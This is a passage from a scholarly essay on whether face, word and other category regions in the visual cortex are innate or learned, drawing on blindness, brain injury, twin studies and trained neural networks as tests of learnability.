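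Arcaro and Livingstone's account is compatible with the first two results. The layout of retinotopic connections persists in people born blind, so the face region could still occupy the central part of a visual map that has never received input from the eyes. They attribute the preference for curves to visual neurons that respond best to short edges, and that preference need not extend to objects that people touch. They also explain how touch signals could reach the face region. The same chemical gradients order the maps for vision, touch and hearing, so the maps line up where they meet. Arcaro and Livingstone speculate that cortex for the centre of gaze is connected to the part of the body map that represents the face.

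Spoken words are harder for this account to explain. Laurence and Margolis cite a 2009 study in which Bradford Mahon and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge the sizes of things they heard named. In both groups, animals and artefacts activated different parts of the ventral cortex, in the same arrangement. The word "elephant" does not correspond to any position on the retina or the skin, so some of the information must come from regions that process meaning. The arrangement could still be learned, because blind people learn a great deal from conversation. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports similar brain responses in blind and sighted people even to words for events involving light, which blind people know about only from what others tell them.

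Blind people have also had decades of experience of hearing voices and touching faces, so the studies show that a response to faces can develop at this site without sight, but not that it can develop without experience. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, researchers trained people born blind for about 12 hours to recognise cartoon faces that a device had converted into sound. Afterwards, the fusiform gyrus responded more to these faces than to words in a new alphabet that the participants had practised for about as long. It also responded more to the faces they had learned than to unfamiliar ones. The site seems predisposed to process faces, but its responses also depended on what the participants had learned.

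These results seem to conflict with those from macaques that saw no faces in their first year and did not develop normal face patches, even though they could hear other monkeys and touch their own faces. One possible explanation is that the monkeys' cortex received plenty of visual input from hands and objects, which competed with touch and hearing, whereas a blind person's cortex receives no such input. The monkeys were also scanned only while viewing pictures, so the scans do not show how the same cortex would have responded to a face that a monkey touched.

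Blindness does change how the ventral cortex responds to faces and language. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* compared 20 people born blind, who touched faces, read Braille and listened to speech, with 28 sighted people, who did similar tasks using vision. In the sighted group, only the left ventral cortex responded to written language, and the areas that did so were separate from those that responded to faces. In the blind group, both sides responded to language, and on the left the responses to language and faces overlapped. The researchers suggest that this part of the cortex has an innate predisposition for communication, and that sight helps to separate faces from words. Such a predisposition would still be domain-specific, but its domain would be broader than faces.

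Studies of people born with cataracts that were later removed give mixed evidence on whether early sight matters once vision becomes available. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation*, found that after a short period of early blindness, the early visual cortex represented simple features poorly, but the ventral cortex responded normally to categories. Padikkal (2025), in *Sight and Sound*, describes work by Katarzyna Rączy, Brigitte Röder and colleagues, who concluded that face recognition requires early visual experience. The short duration of blindness in Mattioni's participants may explain the difference.

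### Language in the visual cortex

Laurence and Margolis emphasise regions that keep their usual function in blind people, but some parts of the visual cortex take on a very different one. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), in *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, tested whether the visual cortex of people born blind processes language or merely responds to difficult tasks. They made the language task easier than the comparison tasks, so a region that merely responded to difficulty would respond less to language. In one experiment, participants answered 82% of questions correctly after listening to stories, but 54% in a task using speech played backwards. In blind participants, the left visual cortex, including the site of V1, responded more to the stories than to the backwards speech.

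A second experiment tested the effects of sentence structure and word meaning separately. Participants heard ordinary sentences, grammatical sentences with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives, lists of words, lists of nonsense words, and backward speech. Three areas in the blind participants' left visual cortex responded more to speech with sentence structure and more to speech with real words, as the usual language regions do. An area in the right visual cortex that responded to sound did not respond differently to these conditions.

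Activity alone does not prove that a region contributes to a task. But Bedny and colleagues also cite experiments in which magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made blind people worse at reading Braille and at thinking of a verb to go with a noun. They conclude that a region can take part in language without the inborn circuitry of the usual language areas.

This is the best human evidence against the claim that visual cortex always keeps its function. The responses were mainly on the left, the usual side for language, and part of the region had unusually strong resting correlations with language areas in the frontal lobe. This pattern fits the view that connections determine where a function develops, and is much harder to explain if these areas are innately specialised for seeing. A nativist can reply that the specialised system for language is in the frontal and temporal lobes and merely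 recruits idle tissue elsewhere.

### Injuries and genetic conditions

Surgeons removed the left hemisphere of a boy known as EB when he was two and a half. Language usually depends on that hemisphere, but within about two years he had recovered much of his ability to speak and understand. At 14 his language was normal in most respects, though he still had trouble with a few things, such as reading words borrowed from other languages. Laura Danelli and colleagues scanned him and found that he used regions in the right hemisphere that mirrored the usual language regions in the left.

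Laurence and Margolis argue that if cortex were interchangeable, EB's language areas could have ended up anywhere in the right hemisphere. They think the two hemispheres contain some potential duplicates, and that EB used the ones on the right. But the right hemisphere has a mirror-image set of maps and connections, so general-purpose learning would probably have put language in the matching places too. EB had also been learning language for two years before the operation, and his right hemisphere may already have been involved. His case is evidence against fully interchangeable cortex, but few empiricists defend that view. It isn't evidence against general-purpose learning in a cortex with an inborn layout.

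Studies of early strokes also suggest that the same part of one hemisphere can handle two functions that are usually divided between the hemispheres. Word recognition usually depends more on the left ventral cortex, and face recognition more on the right. According to Engstrom, people who had a stroke on the left early in life process both words and faces on the right, and their face recognition does not suffer.

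The patient known as Adam had a very different outcome after brain damage at one day old that affected the ventral visual cortex on both sides. When Martha Farah and colleagues tested him at 16, he could recognise most objects well enough for everyday life, but he could not recognise faces. His knowledge of non-living things was normal or nearly so, but he did no better than chance on questions about living things, including questions unrelated to their appearance. Farah and Carol Rabinowitz concluded that the genome specifies both the distinction between living and non-living things and where the brain stores knowledge of living things.

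Adam never recovered these abilities despite 16 years of experience, so his remaining cortex could not take over every function. His face blindness fits nativism and the empiricist reply equally well. If only certain parts of the ventral cortex receive detailed information from the centre of gaze, and he lost those parts on both sides, no other region would have had the input it needed to learn faces. EB, by contrast, still had one complete hemisphere.

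Adam's missing knowledge of animals is stronger evidence for nativism, because he could have learned many facts about animals by listening. He also had difficulty with non-visual facts, which counts against the empiricist explanation that knowledge of living things depends more on visual features. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization. A position paper* (Gainotti, 2015) raises a problem for the nativist explanation. Patients who lose knowledge of living things often lose knowledge of musical instruments as well, and those who lose knowledge of artefacts often lose knowledge of body parts. These groupings make more sense if the brain organises knowledge by how people acquire it, through sight and sound or through handling things, though some researchers attribute them to poorly matched tests. Gainotti concludes that the evidence is not yet enough to decide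 between the two models. Adam is also only one person, and no one can know exactly what his injury destroyed.

Genetic conditions provide similar evidence in people without a brain injury. Bradley Duchaine and colleagues studied Edward, who had lifelong difficulty recognising faces. They altered photographs by moving the eyes in a face or the windows in a house. Edward noticed the changes to houses as well as other people did, but he scored three standard deviations below average on faces. He matched headless bodies normally. These tests ruled out several general explanations, such as a problem judging the spacing between features.

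We still can't infer from a selective deficit what the genes specify. Dyslexia runs in families and can affect reading while leaving other abilities intact, but no one has genes that evolved for reading. A genetic difference can disrupt a general process that one skill depends on more than others do. Edward's mature brain clearly had a problem specific to faces, but a more general problem during development could have caused it.

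### Regions for words and Pokémon

The word region, which only readers have, appears within a few millimetres of the same place in readers of very different scripts, and blind people activate it when they read Braille. Laurence and Margolis adopt the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's broadly nativist explanation that the region has innate connections and computational properties that suit it to recognising words, and that cultures have developed scripts it can handle easily.

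In 2016 Zeynep Saygin, Kanwisher and colleagues tested the role of connections by scanning the same children at about five, before they could read, and again at about eight. The word region was absent at five and present at eight. The researchers could use each child's fibre connections at five to predict where the region would appear. This is better evidence than a scan of adults, because the connections existed before the children learned to read, so reading could not have created them.

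Some of these connections may exist from birth. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) examined resting scans of babies less than a week old. The future site of the word region already correlated more strongly with language regions than neighbouring sites did. Those neighbours also respond more to the centre of gaze, so central vision alone does not explain the word region's exact location. But *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* reports that the word region's particular link with Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, appeared only at about six, when children normally start learning to read, and continued to strengthen until at least age 20.

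The brain's word region is a problem for the final step of the argument from neural wiring. It has a consistent location, its early connections predict that location, and it responds to the same content through sight or touch. The face region shares all three features, which Laurence and Margolis treat as signs of innate specialisation. Yet evolution cannot have specialised any region for text. A nativist can answer that evolution specialised the region for something else, such as linking what people see to what they say, and that reading uses that region. That may be true, but an empiricist can say the same about faces. The next step is to find out whether the inborn connections carry one kind of information or many.

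Pokémon characters have no ancient counterpart. In 2019 Jesse Gomez, Michael Barnett and Kalanit Grill-Spector scanned adults who had spent much of their childhood playing Pokémon on a handheld console, and adults who had not. The players had a region that responded more to the characters than to other categories, in a similar place in each player. Because the console's screen was small, the players had always seen the characters near the centre of gaze, and the region formed in cortex that represents the centre. The players had chosen to play, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it seems unlikely that an inborn Pokémon region made them want the game.

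The centre of gaze does not explain the location of every region. Daniel-Hertz, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *An Eccentricity Gradient Reversal across High-Level Visual Cortex*, tested 27 people and found that a limb region next to the face regions favours the edge of vision, where researchers had expected cortex to favour the centre. People usually see limbs at the edge of vision, so experience may have shaped this preference. Op de Beeck, Pillet and Ritchie, in *Factors determining where category-selective areas emerge in visual cortex*, propose that a learned region forms where cortex already prefers some property of the stimulus, is at a suitable stage of visual processing, and has the right connections to regions outside the visual system.

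What people do with the things they see also matters. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, van der Linden, Murre and van Turennout (2008) created six types of imaginary bird that were hard to tell apart. Twelve adults trained for two hours a day over three days, with correct feedback on two types, random feedback on another two, and no practice with the remaining two. By the end, they could tell apart clear examples of the types with correct feedback about 90% of the time, but they had barely improved on the types with random feedback.

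After training, part of the right fusiform gyrus responded more to the types participants had learned than to the untrained types. It responded less to the types they had seen just as often but had not learned to distinguish. Training changed how existing cortex responded rather than creating a new region, but the result shows that adults' ventral cortex can still learn categories.

### Twins and heritability

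Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar brain responses than fraternal twins, genetic differences probably help to explain why people's responses differ. In 2007 Thad Polk and colleagues compared 24 pairs of twins and found that activity patterns for faces and places were more alike in identical twins, but patterns for chairs and made-up words were not.

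Abbasi, Duncan and Rajimehr (2020), in *Genetic influence is linked to cortical morphology in category-selective areas*, studied a much larger sample of 134 identical and 78 fraternal twin pairs. Identical twins had more similar brain responses to faces, bodies and places than fraternal twins did. The genetic influence varied within each region and, where it was significant, explained about 25% of the differences between people on average. It was weaker for the face regions as a group than for the body or place regions, although the fusiform face area and one other face region had strong effects.

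Abbasi and colleagues also found that the points in face regions where responses were heritable tended to lie on ridges, where the cortex was thicker. In place regions, such points tended to lie at the bottom of grooves, where it was thinner. Identical twins have more similar folds too, but the points where folding or thickness was heritable hardly overlapped with the points where responses were heritable, so similar brain shapes could not explain the similar responses.

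These studies estimate heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between people. The simplest definition is h² = V_G / V_P, where V_G is the variance due to genes and V_P is the total variance. Researchers can estimate it from twins as h² ≈ 2(r_MZ − r_DZ), where r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins. The formula doubles the difference because fraternal twins share only half of the relevant genetic variation. It also assumes that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments. Abbasi and colleagues fitted a related model without a separate term for the environment that twins share, so their heritability estimates could include some effects of growing up together.

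Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is due to genetic differences, not whether a trait is innate. Genes direct the growth of five fingers on each hand, but when people have fewer, the cause is usually an accident, so the number of fingers has low heritability. If everyone had the same innate face circuit, its heritability would be zero. The weaker genetic influence on face regions is therefore no evidence against nativism.

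A learned trait can also be highly heritable. Abbasi and colleagues cite evidence that responses to words are heritable, contrary to what Polk found for made-up words. They suggest that the heritable part may be the underlying representation of central vision. Genes can also influence the brain by changing what people experience. John Constantino and colleagues reported in 2017 that identical twin toddlers were much more alike than fraternal twins in how long they looked at people's eyes in films. A child who looks at faces more gets more practice with them, so even a face region built entirely by learning could have heritable differences. Twin studies show that genes matter, but they cannot distinguish a gene that helps build a face circuit from one that affects attention.

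### Does cortex reorganise at all?

Nativists and empiricists usually agree that cortex sometimes takes on a new function, but disagree about how often and how freely this happens. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reject the shared assumption in *Against cortical reorganisation*, arguing that most reported changes reveal or strengthen abilities the tissue already had.

Part of Makin and Krakauer's case rests on how researchers draw brain maps, which typically assign each point of cortex to the input that drives it most strongly and ignore weaker ones. If the strongest input disappears, the map will assign that point to the next strongest, even if that second input hasn't changed. In the standard example, a finger loses its nerve supply and its patch of the touch cortex begins to respond to the neighbouring fingers. They argue that signals from those fingers were already reaching the patch but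 were hidden by the stronger signal, whereas textbooks describe the neighbours as taking over.

Later evidence from amputation supports them. In 2025 Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues reported scans of three people before and after surgeons removed an arm. When the patients tried to move their missing fingers, the hand area was active in much the same pattern as before, and the neighbouring lip area had not expanded into it. But all three were adults, whose maps had formed long before, so the scans cannot show how freely an infant's cortex might develop.

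Makin and Krakauer's critique weakens a common empiricist argument, because if apparent takeovers only reveal existing abilities, they do not show that any piece of cortex can learn any function. The critique also supports Laurence and Margolis's claim that plasticity is constrained, but not their further claim that the constraints come from innate special-purpose systems. An ability that existed before an amputation could still have come from years of learning. In someone born blind, an existing ability must have developed without sight, but it could still have depended on other kinds of experience.

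The visual cortex's response to language in blind people is hard for nativists to explain, even if blindness doesn't create the ability. Sighted people also have connections from the frontal lobe to visual areas, and blindness may simply make their effects easier to detect. But magnetic pulses over this cortex disrupt blind people's use of language, so it seems to help with language. If it can do so without blindness, its abilities must be general enough to help with sentences as well as with edges and shapes.

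## The argument that a trained network can test learnability

Experiments on animals and studies of unusual human cases can show that experience affects a brain structure, but they rarely show whether general-purpose learning could have built it. Researchers can test this more directly with an artificial neural network, because they choose what the network starts with and everything it learns from. These tests are about learnability, or whether a given learner can acquire a structure from a given body of experience.

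### The claim that experience is too poor

Nativists argue that experience contains too little information to account for what people know. Leibniz argued this way about the truths of arithmetic, and Chomsky's version, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, concerns grammar. An English-speaking child learns to turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" A rule that moves the first "is" to the front would fit this example, but it would also turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" Chomsky held that children don't make this mistake, although they seldom hear sentences that would rule it out. He concluded that they are born favouring rules about phrases over rules about the order of words. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are.

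The argument about the cortex has the same form. The first premise is that people have some structure S, such as a region that responds mainly to faces. The second is that no general-purpose learner could acquire S from the experience E that an infant has had by the time S appears. The conclusion is that the infant must have something innate that is specialised for S. The second premise is hard to support because it covers every possible general-purpose learner, including those no one has thought of yet.

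A trained network could refute that claim, by the following argument:

1. Before training, the network does not have S.
2. Neither the network's architecture nor its objective encodes S.
3. The training data are no richer than E in any way that bears on S.
4. After training, the network has S.
5. So at least one general-purpose learner can acquire S from E, and the nativist's claim is false.

Most disputes about particular networks concern steps 2 to 4. A training objective can encode a structure openly, as when researchers train a network to name both individual faces and objects and then look for separate face units. It can also do so less visibly. For example, grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves about, and critics of network models of these cells argue that the designers' choices built the regular pattern into the models.

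The richness of a network's data is hard to compare with that of a child's because the two differ in kind. No child sees a million correctly labelled photographs, but a child can walk round an object, pick it up and watch it move.

Step 4 can fail when a network does well for the wrong reason. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers added to each photograph a pixel that indicated its category. The networks learned to classify by the pixel instead of by the object shown, even when a person could hardly see the pixel. From their scores alone, they would have seemed to have learned to recognise objects.

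### What success does and doesn't establish

The nativist claims that no general-purpose learner would acquire a given structure from a given experience. A single general-purpose learner that does acquire the structure from that experience makes the claim false, whether or not the learner works like a brain.

A network that learns a structure shows that the structure can be learned, but not that brains learn it. For example, a network can learn to detect the direction of motion from video, but zebrafish embryos that developed under an anaesthetic, with no neurons firing, still grew circuits that respond to the direction of motion. Evolution can build in something learnable because an animal that has it from the start avoids the time and danger of learning it.

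A network's success therefore matters most to people who think S is innate only because they cannot see how anyone could learn it. It has less effect on Laurence and Margolis's argument from neural wiring, which relies on the limits of plasticity. Locke's argument from economy would settle the matter in the empiricist's favor only if empiricism is the default view, which Laurence and Margolis deny. If it is not the default, evidence from real brains has to decide between the two explanations.

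### Training as evolution or as a lifetime's learning

In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) instead use networks to ask why the brain performs a task in one way and not another, whereas neuroscientists usually ask how it performs the task. They optimise a network for a task that people perform and check whether it develops the same features as people do. If it does, the brain may have those features because they suit the task. The brain could have become optimised for the task over evolution or within one person's lifetime.

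The human tendency to divide colours into categories is an example. In a reply published with the journal version of Bowers's critique, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Jelmer de Vries and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a network trained to recognise objects with one trained to classify scenes. Only the object network developed colour categories like those of humans, which suggests that recognising objects favours such categories. But natural selection could have favoured them over millions of years, or each child could acquire them by learning about objects, and the experiment doesn't show which.

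If training stands for a lifetime's learning, the random starting weights represent the newborn's cortex and the photographs represent childhood experience. If training stands for evolution, the photographs represent what the newborn's ancestors saw, and the finished weights represent what the newborn inherits. On the evolutionary reading, a network that developed face units would be a model of how an innate face system evolved. The learnability argument needs the lifetime reading, because its third step compares the training data with one infant's experience.

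Bowers and colleagues also doubt that optimising for one task is a good model of evolution, which modifies existing animals under pressures that change over time. They cite a simulation in which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved virtual robots. Robots selected for doing something new ended up walking further than robots selected for walking. So a brain could have a feature that suits a task without having been under pressure to perform it, and a network optimised for that task might miss how the feature arose.

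### Why failure is weaker evidence

When a network does not acquire S, one learner has failed with one objective and one set of data, and a different combination might have worked. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, describe the general problem, which goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem and to Quine. A theory predicts an observation only together with further assumptions, so if the observation does not occur, either the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. When planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Here, the theory is that general-purpose learning can produce S, and the further assumptions include that the architecture and training data are suitable.

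The data can make a great difference. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, review evidence that networks trained on realistic data generalise differently from networks trained on simplified data. Animals also perform very differently in natural and artificial settings. In a standard laboratory task with two options, mice typically need 10,000 trials to reach about 67% accuracy. In a maze with 63 junctions, they learned an efficient path after about ten rewards. Anyone who had seen only the laboratory task would badly underestimate what mice can learn. (A nativist could add that a maze is much like a burrow, and that mice may have innate equipment for burrows.)

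Repeated failure by networks to learn a structure is some evidence for nativism. The evidence is stronger if researchers have varied the architecture, objective and data, and if the networks had more experience than the animal gets. It is also stronger if the same networks easily learned other structures of similar complexity, since this rules out the possibility that they are poor learners in general. The best evidence would be a set of networks that all failed until someone added one particular bias. That bias would be a candidate for what is innate, although it might also help with learning many other kinds of content.

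Bowers and colleagues emphasise, among other failures, that networks do not respond to the relations between an object's parts as people do. In 1996 John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to recognise figures made of lines. People often confused a figure with an altered version that kept the same relations between lines, but rarely with one in which a line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. Malhotra and colleagues found that networks confused the original with both versions, even after explicit training on such relations. Bowers and colleagues suggest that networks may need an additional mechanism. This result is stronger evidence than an ordinary failure because a lack of relevant training cannot explain it, but it covers only the kinds of network that the researchers tried.

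### Inductive bias

Many rules fit any set of examples, so a learner needs something besides the examples to choose among them. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some rules before it sees data. Suppose the training pictures show only cat-shaped things with fur, labelled "cat", and elephant-shaped things with wrinkled skin, labelled "elephant". A learner that uses a rule about shape and one that uses a rule about texture both get every training picture right. The table shows how these two rules and two others classify new pictures that mix the features.

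| Rule that fits the training pictures | Cat shape, elephant skin | Elephant shape, cat fur |
|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | cat | elephant |
| Go by texture | elephant | cat |
| "Elephant" only if both features are an elephant's | cat | cat |
| "Elephant" if either feature is an elephant's | elephant | elephant |

These four rows cover every possible way to label the two new pictures. The learner that goes by shape gets two pictures right in the first row, none in the second, and one in each of the others, for a total of four out of eight. If each row is equally likely to be the truth, that is the same as guessing. The learner that goes by texture also gets four out of eight, as does any other learner.

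This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. If m of n possible inputs have appeared in training and each input has one of two labels, there are 2^(n−m) ways to label the rest, all consistent with the training data. Averaged over all these labellings, every learner is right half the time on inputs it has not seen. One learner can do better than another only if some labellings are more likely than others and its bias matches the likely ones.

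In a similar real experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues put an elephant's skin texture on a cat's shape. People call the result a cat, but a network trained on ordinary photographs classified it as an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. Shape and texture nearly always go together in ordinary photographs, so training on them did not favor shape over texture.

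The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner with no bias cannot generalise. This is sometimes taken to favour nativism, but empiricists already accept that general-purpose learners have innate structure. The theorem does not show that the bias must be specific to faces or grammar, because a bias can be useful across almost everything an animal encounters. Doerig and colleagues give the example of convolutional networks, in which all the units in a group detect the same feature at different places in the image. When such a network learns to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect that edge everywhere. This helps with seeing objects of any kind, since they can appear in any position, but it would not help with smell.

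Researchers can also ask whether people and networks differ in bias or only in experience. Malhotra and colleagues invented objects that a learner could classify either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape, and could not learn to use some of the other features. Networks relied on the other features, even after training had taught them to use shape. The researchers infer that different training histories do not explain the difference. But the networks had learned to use shape only in photographs, whereas the people had spent years handling solid objects, so experience could still explain some of the difference.

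### Direct fit

In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argue that learners need much less built-in knowledge than psychologists have assumed, if they have enough connections and enough data. On the direct-fit view, a brain or a large network needs only to fit a dense sample of the world, whereas psychologists usually look for a few simple rules behind behaviour. Hasson and colleagues compare this fitting with natural selection, which also produces well-adapted solutions without understanding the problem.

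A learner of this kind generalises by interpolation, filling in between examples it has seen. Suppose it is learning y = x² and has seen every whole number from 0 to 10. If it draws straight lines between neighbouring points, it estimates 30.5 at x = 5.5, where the true value is 30.25. If it extends its last line to x = 20, it estimates 290, where the true value is 400. It has not discovered the rule, but its estimates will usually be close if nearly everything it meets lies between 0 and 10. An infant who sees faces for hours every day may likewise handle most new faces by interpolating between those it has seen.

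If this is right, poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments often underestimate how much experience there is. But direct fit cannot explain an ability that appears before the learner has had dense experience, such as a newborn's preference for face-like patterns. It also still requires an inductive bias, since drawing straight lines between points is itself a bias. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard networks could memorise about a million images of random noise with randomly assigned labels. There was nothing in those data to generalise, so the ability to fit data does not guarantee learning anything useful. Bowers and colleagues count this ability to memorise noise as another difference between networks and people.

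### Whether resemblance shows a shared mechanism

Researchers often go beyond learnability and conclude from the similarity between a network's activity and the brain's that the network works as the brain does. Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that this inference is a fallacy. A model that does what people do should produce outputs that correlate with human data, but so could a model that does something else. They compare two clocks that look identical and keep the same time, although one has cogs and the other a microchip. Opening the digital clock would not show how the cogs in the other clock turn.

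Guest and Martin also object to a double standard. Researchers count a network's match with human data as evidence that it works like a brain, but when tiny changes to a photograph make the network call a panda a gibbon, they say it needs better training. Treating success and failure differently is reasonable when testing the claim that no general-purpose learner could acquire S, because one success refutes that claim, but not when testing the claim that the brain works like a particular network.

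Bowers and colleagues show how misleading resemblance can be. Marin Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which the position of a small patch of pixels indicated the category. They then used representational similarity analysis, the method the Dublin researchers used to compare infants with adults and with AlexNet. With the patches in certain positions, the network resembled a macaque's temporal cortex about as closely as a network trained on normal photographs did, even though it was classifying by the patches. Rankings of networks also vary with the test used. Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, had two tests for V1 at the time, and the networks' scores on them correlated at only 0.42.

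Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, examine another measure, linear mapping, which predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units. Researchers choose the weights using some images and test them on others. The sum may draw on information that the network does not use to recognise objects, so a good prediction does not necessarily mean that the network and the brain share a mechanism. In a more demanding test, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design artificial images that drove sites in a macaque's V4, an area midway along the ventral stream, beyond their usual maximum response. Grujičić and Illari regard this as progress in predicting and controlling the brain, but not yet as an explanation of how it recognises objects.

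Many researchers defend network modelling against these criticisms. In another reply to Bowers, Tal Golan and colleagues argue that networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of some networks does not refute the whole approach. They point out that researchers responded to the discovery that networks rely on texture by developing training methods that make networks rely more on larger-scale structure. Doerig and colleagues similarly argue that a research programme should be judged by whether it keeps producing new predictions that turn out to be right. This is a good defence of the programme, but it does not support any particular claim about the brain. If networks can express any hypothesis, it is not surprising that some network resembles the brain.

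Another objection is that neuroscientists are replacing one black box with another. Thompson replies in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that whether a network is a black box depends on what one wants to know. Researchers can inspect every weight in a network, which no one can do with a brain, but they may still not understand what the weights do together.

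Carvalho and Lampinen describe a case in which networks helped to settle a dispute. Researchers disagreed about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to pick the odd one out from a set of pictures. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from earlier experiments through trained vision networks. People needed the region only when the networks' representations alone were not enough to identify the odd one out. The experiments had seemed to conflict because researchers had called both kinds of picture set "complex".

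Guest and Martin's criticism is weaker against the learnability argument than against claims about mechanism. We can't learn how cogs work from a digital clock, but the clock does prove that a device can keep time without them. Similarly, a network that recognises faces proves that a learner can acquire the ability without an innate face system, however the brain does it. The criticism has more force when the structure in question is a feature of the cortex itself, such as a face patch or a map. Researchers then have to show that the network has the same feature, which they can do only by measuring how similar the network is to the cortex.

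### Four conditions for a test

A network is a fair test of whether a structure is learnable only if the learner, the objective, the data and the measure of similarity meet certain conditions.

1. The learner must not already contain the structure. Researchers should describe everything they built in and test the network before training as well as after it. This matters because networks with random weights often predict brain activity fairly well, so a match after training may owe little to learning.

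2. The objective must not specify the structure, and it should be one that an animal could pursue without a teacher. The choice can change the result. Barton Anderson, Katherine Storrs and Roland Fleming studied how people judge the glossiness of surfaces. A network trained on the correct answers did not predict human judgements. Networks trained only to summarise and predict images made the same pattern of errors as people.

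3. The data must be no richer, in ways that matter to the structure, than what the animal has experienced by the age at which the structure appears. For a face region in a five-month-old, that means five months of an infant's blurred and repetitive view, together with any activity before birth. If a network succeeds with poorer data than the infant had, the case for learnability is stronger. If it fails with poorer data, the missing experience may be the reason.

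4. The measure of similarity must be able to tell the structure apart from a shortcut that produces the same score. Researchers should choose it before they see the results and check it by changing one feature of the images at a time, as Geirhos and colleagues did with shape and texture. To claim that a network has a face region, for example, they should show that its units prefer faces to other round objects, and that switching those units off impairs face recognition more than object recognition.

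## Networks that divide into specialised parts

Neurologists have long used brain damage to find out which abilities depend on separate tissue. If damage to one region impairs face recognition but spares object recognition, and damage to another does the reverse, the result is a double dissociation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies the same standard to artificial networks. Researchers more often measure selectivity, which is how much more a unit responds to one kind of input than to others. Lesioning a network avoids two problems with this approach. A unit can respond more to faces without helping to recognise them, and because single units in most language models respond to mixtures of features, looking at one unit at a time could miss a group that does a specialised job.

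### One network for faces and objects

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, tested the hypothesis that the brain handles faces separately because a system that has to recognise both faces and objects does best if it divides the work. They first trained one network to identify people from photographs of their faces and another to name kinds of object. Each performed poorly on the other's task, so the features that distinguish kinds of object are evidently not much help in distinguishing people. They then trained a single network on both tasks, without setting aside any units for either. To find out whether it had divided the work anyway, they ranked the units in each layer by how much they contributed to each task. They switched off the units that mattered most for faces and tested the network on both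 tasks, then did the same with the units that mattered most for objects. Each of these lesions mainly harmed the task to which the switched-off units had contributed most.

A segregation index can express such a result as one number. One version is S = (d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂), averaged over the two kinds of lesion, where d₁ is the fall in performance on the targeted task and d₂ is the fall on the other task. It is 0 if performance falls equally on both tasks and 1 if it falls only on the targeted task. Falls of 60 and 20 percentage points, for example, would give 40/80 = 0.5. Dobs and colleagues concluded that their network had separated itself into one system for faces and another for objects. The first two networks performed poorly on each other's tasks, which suggests that the separation arose because the two tasks benefit from different features.

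Networks trained to recognise food or cars alongside other objects also divided, to varying degrees. Cars are a useful case because evolution cannot have prepared anyone to recognise them. The food result seemed not to match the brain, which had no known food region at the time, but later research has largely removed the mismatch. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, list food with faces, bodies and text as the categories that selectively activate the most points in the ventral visual cortex.

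These results also bear on selective deficits such as Edward's lifelong difficulty with faces but not with houses. A network that starts with random weights can develop a part whose removal mainly impairs performance on faces, so a double dissociation is evidence of how a mature system works but not of how it developed.

Dobs and colleagues, however, supplied the face task themselves, by labelling each photograph with the person's identity and training the network to predict it. The objective was therefore partly specific to faces. Their result does not show that a generic objective produces a face system, so the second step of the learnability argument fails. The experiment explains why a brain with both tasks might divide, but not where the face task comes from. A nativist could say that evolution gave infants the goal of telling people apart, and an empiricist could say that infants learn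 to do so because it matters who is holding them.

The face task a network is trained on also affects how closely it resembles people. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, note that networks reproduce several peculiarities of human face perception, such as trouble with upside-down faces, only if they are trained to identify individuals. They compared five networks on pareidolia, which is seeing faces in ordinary objects. Only the network trained both to identify people and to categorise objects relied on features such as "eyes" when it classified these objects as faces. A network trained only to detect faces, or to name objects, may therefore fail to reproduce much of human face perception.

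### Specialised units without labels

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet without category labels. They used about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures of a thousand kinds of thing. The self-supervised objective rewards the network for giving similar outputs to two altered versions of the same photograph, and for making each number in the output carry different information from the others. The network therefore learns to tell photographs apart.

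To look for specialised units, the researchers used pictures that neuroscientists use to find category-selective regions in people. They found separate sets of units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes and words, and the preferences held for a second set of 400 pictures. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of the four categories. The figure in an untrained network was 14.6%, but those weaker preferences did not hold for the second set.

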